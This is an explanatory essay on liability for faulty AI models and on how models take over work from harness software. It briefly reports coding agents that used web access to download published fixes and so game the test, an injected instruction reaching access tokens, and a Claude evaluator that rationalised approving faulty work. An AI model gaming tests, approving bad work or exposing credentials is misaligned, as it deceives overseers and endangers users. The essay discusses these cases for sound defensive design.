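| High-risk uses such as hiring and credit, including Article 25 | 2 December 2027 |
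| High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Fine-tuning makes a developer the provider of a new general-purpose model only if it changes the model significantly. The European Commission assumes a significant change when fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original model. Freshfields, a law firm, explains that a developer who can't estimate the original model's training computing should set the threshold at a third of 10²⁵ operations if that model has systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ if it doesn't.

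The shop is very unlikely to reach even the lower threshold. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, so fine-tuning a model with 7 billion weights on 10 million tokens takes about 4.2 × 10¹⁷ operations. The threshold is nearly 80,000 times higher. However, the amount of computing is a poor guide to danger, because a small amount of fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards. The Directive's test is better suited to injuries, since it depends on whether a change alters the product's purpose or performance and increases the risk.

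### The United States

American product liability is mostly state law, and courts have long disagreed about whether software is a product. The most relevant ruling came in May 2025 in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case brought by the mother of a 14-year-old boy who died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot. A federal court in Florida let her product liability claims proceed where they concerned defects in the app's design, but not where they concerned the ideas its chatbots expressed. It also let her pursue Google as the alleged maker of a component, the underlying language model. The court decided only that the case could continue and did not rule on whether the app was defective. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case produced no precedent from a higher court.

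Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute what caused the injury or whether they could have foreseen it. California's SB 53 requires the largest model developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but the state collects the fines for violations, so the law doesn't compensate injured people.

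### What the contracts shift

Contracts can shift much of the cost of a faulty model from one company to another. In their standard business terms in force in 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic promised to defend customers against claims that the model's output infringed copyright or similar rights. They made no such promise about injuries from bad advice, and generally capped their own liability at about a year's fees.

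Suppose the shop paid €500 in fees last year and now owes the injured customer €20,000. Even if the model caused all the harm, the cap would leave the shop with €19,500 of the bill. The Directive forbids a contract from limiting what the injured person can claim, so the customer could still claim the whole sum from the provider. It doesn't clearly forbid a cap between the two companies, but it expressly lets small software makers agree with their business customers that they won't have to repay such costs, which could imply that large providers can't have the same protection. National courts will have to decide whether the cap is valid.

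### Where liability should fall

The best argument for making providers pay is that they can correct a shared fault once for every product. Suppose 1,000 shops use the same model, and a fault in it injures one customer at each shop. If each injury costs €20,000, the total is €20 million. If the provider could fix the fault for €1 million, it should, and full liability gives it a reason to. But if customers sue only the shops, and each shop can recover at most €500 from the provider, the provider owes at most €500,000, half the price of the fix. The shops would still have a reason to prevent the injuries, but they cannot retrain the model.

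However, the provider can't foresee every use. The same model may write product descriptions for one customer and give electrical advice for another, and only the product developer knows what is at stake. A provider liable for everything might raise its prices, forbid risky uses or stop releasing weights. The Directive partly meets this objection, because courts must consider which uses were reasonably foreseeable and the provider isn't liable for defects in the shop's design. Questions about damaged appliances are foreseeable for a model sold for customer support.

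The argument for making the product developer pay is that it controls the prompt, the retrieved documents and the checks. It can test the product on the kinds of questions its customers ask and refuse to launch if the results are poor. It would have less reason to do this if it could always pass the cost to the provider. But even a long series of successful tests can miss a rare fault, and the provider may change the model after the developer has tested it. A small developer may also go bankrupt before it can compensate anyone.

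Letting the injured person claim from both companies is therefore better than choosing one in advance. The companies can then divide the cost according to what caused the fault, which they can determine from their logs and test results. A low cap on what the shop can recover from the other company undermines this, because who pays then depends mainly on whom the customer sued. A shop with little bargaining power can't do much about the cap, but it can buy insurance and keep its assistant from answering questions about electrical safety.

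## Models that take over the work of the surrounding software

A software component, such as a payment library, normally does the same job in every version. A foundation model's abilities grow from one version to the next, and it can take over work that the surrounding software used to do. A developer who treats the model as one part among many may therefore be designing around a division of labour that won't last.

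### The moving boundary

Lu and colleagues raise this problem themselves, although they also call models building blocks. They expected the model to serve at first as a connector between narrower models and ordinary programs. In their taxonomy, a connector can pass data between programs, coordinate their work, convert data between formats, and do supporting jobs such as keeping chat logs. In the online shop, the model would turn the complaint about the kettle into an order lookup, decide that the lookup comes before the refund, and convert the result into the format the refund program needs.

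They thought that within ten years the models might absorb most of the other software. A few foundation models for text, images and sound might work as a chain, passing each other messages in ordinary language, or one very large model might do nearly everything. Their examples of the single model are PaLM-E, which handles language, images and robot sensor data together, and Tesla's work on a model that turns driving data into driving decisions with no hand-written code in between. The single-model forecast isn't quite consistent, because they write that such a system needs "no external components" but then list software that may remain, including risk assessment.

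Lu and colleagues call this shift of work into the model a "moving boundary". It complicates design because a model may take over only half of a component. Suppose the shop has one program that reads a photographed receipt and then checks whether the customer has met the deadline for returns. A model that can read images makes the receipt-reading code unnecessary, but the deadline is a fixed rule that ordinary code should still apply. If the program doesn't keep the two jobs separate, somebody has to rewrite it.

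They suggest two older design patterns as remedies. The microkernel pattern keeps a small, stable core and puts every other job in its own module. A shop with one module for reading receipts and another for checking dates can remove the receipt reader without changing the date check. The adapter pattern puts a thin layer of code around an interface that has changed. The date check needs a purchase date and an order number in two named fields, so an adapter can prompt the model for a record with those fields and pass it to the date check.

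Both patterns follow Parnas's rule that a module should hide a decision that is likely to change, so engineers already have ways to deal with a moving boundary. But Lu and colleagues concede that many small modules need more communication and can make the system harder to understand. An adapter also preserves only the form of the data, so a misread date would still reach the date check.

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a similar separation in a working service. Anthropic first ran the harness, the session record and the agent's workspace in a single container, an isolated environment on a server. If the container failed, the session was lost. Anthropic then separated the three, and the harness now reaches the workspace through one command that takes a tool's name and some input and returns text. A crashed harness can restart and continue from the session record. The median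 wait for the first token fell by about 60%, because the model no longer needed a container to start first.

### What models have taken over

*Beyond Pipelines* (Sang, Xiao et al., 2025) traces several tasks that moved from hand-written software into models. Developers once prompted a model to plan by reasoning step by step, or gave the problem to a separate planning program. OpenAI's o1 learned to plan through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results, and o3 learned when and how to call tools. Early phone-operating agents used separate programs to find buttons and read text on the screen, while a newer model, UI-TARS, predicts the next tap itself.

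Progress with sound has been less even. OpenAI's GPT-4o can take in speech directly, whereas ChatGPT's earlier voice mode ran three models in sequence. But when an engineer at Anthropic had Claude build a music production program in 2026, the copy of Claude that checked the result couldn't hear the music.

The same engineer found that newer models made parts of the harness unnecessary. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish long tasks too early as it approached the limit of its context window, so the harness cleared the window and started a fresh agent with notes from the last one. Opus 4.5 largely stopped doing this, and the engineer dropped the resets. With Opus 4.6, the engineer also stopped dividing the work into short stages, but kept the planner, because the model built less ambitious programs without it, and the evaluator, because it still caught faults such as a record button that captured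 no sound. These are one person's judgements on a few programs, but they support the engineer's general point that each part of a harness "encodes an assumption about what the model can't do on its own".

Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) reports that Opus 4.6 scored 45.3% on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, and 61.6% when it could write code to filter the results from its tools. In the second setup, the model decides which results to read, but ordinary code running outside the model still does the filtering.

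This kind of absorption is older than today's language models. Schiestle and Imbrie (2025), in *AI System-to-Model Innovation*, use the example of DeepMind's Go programs. AlphaGo had one network to propose moves and another to judge positions. AlphaGo Zero merged the two, learned without human games and beat AlphaGo 100 games to 0, but it kept a conventional search program for looking ahead. Schiestle and Imbrie also find the reverse, that new models lead developers to build new software around them, as language models led to retrieval systems. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) likewise describes abilities moving from the weights into stored memories, written skills and protocols.

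### What has stayed outside

Permissions, records and exact calculation have mostly stayed in ordinary software. One reason, according to *The shift from models to compound AI systems* (Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues, 2024), is that a trained model has been exposed to all of its training data, no matter who is using it. If the shop trained a model on its orders, a customer might be able to extract someone else's address. A harness can instead retrieve only the logged-in customer's orders.

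Better models can make this separation more necessary. In Anthropic's early design, code that Claude had written ran in the same container as the access tokens for other services, so an injected instruction only had to get the model to read them. Anthropic moved the tokens to places that the model's code can't reach. Giving each token narrower permissions instead would have meant guessing what an increasingly capable model couldn't do with a limited token.

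Liu and Han had a similar problem when they tested coding agents for *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026). In 71% of their early trials with DeepSeek and Qwen models, the agent used its web access to download the published fix from GitHub. They discarded those runs and cut off access at the network, where the agent could not restore it.

Anthropic also keeps the full session record outside the model's context window. A model can summarise its own history to save space, but the summary may omit a detail that somebody needs later. For an audit, the shop needs a record that doesn't depend on the model's account of its own actions. Calculation also stays outside the model because, even if the model is good at arithmetic, a short program gives the same refund total every time, and an accountant can check it. The model can write the program and let the computer run it.

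Models have begun to take over even permission checks from the surrounding software. In one mode of Claude Code, a second Claude reads each command and judges whether it is safe to run. Anthropic recommends this only where users trust the general direction of the task, and says dedicated tools may still be worthwhile for some high-stakes actions. The second Claude may also miss a danger that the first missed, since both are copies of the same model.

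Sang and colleagues expect the surrounding software to stop making up for models' weaknesses and to concentrate on services such as agent identity and monitoring. Lu and colleagues expect models to eventually absorb most of the system, including the layer that holds its logs and guardrails. Events so far fit the first forecast better, though the second covers ten years, to about 2033, and could still come true. But logs and guardrails are meant to check the model, and they would lose much of their value if they became part of it, however capable the model is.

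### Many parts or one large model

Zaharia and colleagues argue that systems with many parts will remain the best way to get results even as models improve. They point out that a system can enforce access controls and look up recent information, that filters give developers more control over behaviour, and that products need different balances of quality and cost. An inline code suggestion has to be cheap, while a client might pay several dollars for a correct legal opinion.

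They also argue that better engineering can improve results more than extra training. In their example, a model solves 30% of programming contest problems, and tripling its training budget raises this to 35%. A system that generates many solutions and tests them might reach 80%. That figure is plausible if attempts are independent and the tests reliably identify correct solutions, because at least one of five attempts would then succeed in 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%, of cases. If the model always fails on the same 70% of problems, extra attempts add nothing. Reasoning models now do some of this work themselves by trying several approaches within one reply.

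*Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the harness still adds by comparing mini-SWE-agent, a very simple harness, with OpenCode, a full product. On repairs to existing code, OpenCode's lead shrank from about 6 points with an older Qwen model to 2.7 with the newest. On ProgramBench, where an agent has to recreate a whole program, only the newest models consistently benefited from the more complex harness. The table gives the ProgramBench scores, including those for NanoHarness, which the researchers built by adding five parts to mini-SWE-agent.

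| Harness | Qwen3.7-Max | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | 42.9 | 45.1 |
| NanoHarness | 50.3 | 51.4 |
| OpenCode | 51.7 | 52.5 |
| Claude Code | 52.3 | 52.8 |

Assistant agents with narrow jobs, such as comparing the new program's behaviour with the original's, raised the Qwen model's score by 5.9 points, but compressing the history lowered it by 4.9 points, probably because the model lost details it needed later. Hu and colleagues ran all the models without extended reasoning, so the gains might be smaller in normal use.

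Liu and Han tested seven models on code repair in three harnesses and repeated many runs unchanged. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching harnesses changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, and so did rerunning the same harness. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 to 38 of the 45 in every harness. On a larger set of easier tasks, it scored between 93.1% and 95.1%, which left little room for a harness to help. Some weaker models were more sensitive to the harness. Qwen3.8-27B did 8 to 9 points worse in OpenCode, which didn't continue replies that had reached the length limit. Costs differed between harnesses by less than 10% for some models and by a factor of three to four for another.

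Results outside programming are also mixed. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) cites a study by Starace that used GAIA, a test for general assistants. Starace predicted that better models would depend less on the harness, but the most capable model gained the most from it on the harder questions. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) reports a test on banking rules in which one Qwen model was right in 82.1% of cases when it had to search for the policy and 93.6% when a reviewer checked its work. A recent DeepSeek model did about equally well in every harness.

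A strong model may therefore need only a simple harness for familiar, well-defined work but still benefit from a better one on open-ended tasks. These experiments compare different harnesses and don't test a model without one. Even mini-SWE-agent runs the model's commands and limits the number of steps.

### When the model chooses the steps

Sang and colleagues define the two kinds of agent mathematically. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each situation. In the older design, hand-written software *f* turns the model's policy into the agent's action:

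*a* = *f*(π_model)

In the newer design, the agent's policy is simply the model's:

π_agent = π_model

The second equation is an ideal that few products should try to reach, because it holds only if the harness carries out whatever the model chooses. Suppose the model would approve a late refund with probability 0.9, but the harness blocks all refunds after the deadline. The agent's probability of paying the refund is then zero, even though the model's probability of approving it is still 0.9.

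A developer can view the model as a component of the software, because the harness calls it, or view the software as a component of the model's plan, because the model decides what to do and directs the tools. The same model can even fill both roles at once, when a lead agent gives work to other agents that use it. For safety, it is more useful to ask which part can stop the other. A harness can block a refund, for example, as long as the model cannot change the harness.

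Ge and colleagues therefore treat the whole agent as the software that engineers must specify, test and maintain. Unlike with a single model call, developers must limit what the agent may do and plan for updates that arrive in the middle of a task. Anthropic kept old and new versions of Claude Research running side by side to handle such updates. Among the 355 papers in the survey, the largest share of contributions concerned testing and the smallest concerned requirements, so developers have less research to draw on when they set an agent's limits.

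### Platform, service or supervised worker

Anthropic compares Managed Agents to an operating system, whose command for reading a file works on both a 1970s disk and a modern drive. In this comparison, the interfaces around the model stay stable, and the model behind them can change. Treating the model itself as a platform would require its provider to keep old products working for years, and providers do not promise that kind of compatibility for a model's behaviour. The developer would still have to test each product and would also need a plan for leaving the platform. Schiestle and Imbrie think model providers could become like utilities, or models could become interchangeable commodities. If models become interchangeable, leaving will be easier.

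A developer can also buy the agent as a service. A talk by Anthropic staff, published by AI Engineer (2026), distinguishes three levels.

| What the developer buys | What Anthropic supplies | What the developer still provides |
|---|---|---|
| Messages API | The model's replies | The agent loop and everything needed to run it |
| Claude Agent SDK | A harness to build in | Hosting, scaling and other infrastructure |
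| Claude Managed Agents | The harness, workspace, credential storage, session records and hosting | The product, task, context and knowledge of the field |

At the highest level, the shop no longer has to restart crashed sessions or secure the workspace. But it has to find out where its data goes, whether it can export the session records, and what happens during an outage. It also has to test for changes in a harness it doesn't control, like those that made Claude Code worse in spring 2026. The shop is still legally responsible for its assistant, even though it buys the service.

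Lu and colleagues call some agents "workers", and a developer could manage an agent much like a new employee. The agent would get a goal, its own login, a spending limit and a supervisor who approves actions that are hard to undo. Nobody would have to specify every step. But supervision takes time. At two minutes each, reviewing 1,000 conversations a day would take 33 hours, while reviewing only 50 refund requests would take less than two. A model can do some of the reviewing, but an Anthropic engineer found that Claude initially identified real faults and then generated reasons to approve the result anyway. It became a reasonable judge after several rounds of changes to the prompt.

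The comparison with an employee could also lead a developer to skip engineering work that is still necessary. Employers don't routinely retest their staff, but a model needs retesting because its provider can replace it overnight. A fault in a model affects every conversation that triggers it, whereas a careless employee affects a limited number of customers. The shop can use the comparison to decide how much authority to give an agent, but it still needs the version records, release tests and spare model that it would keep for a component.
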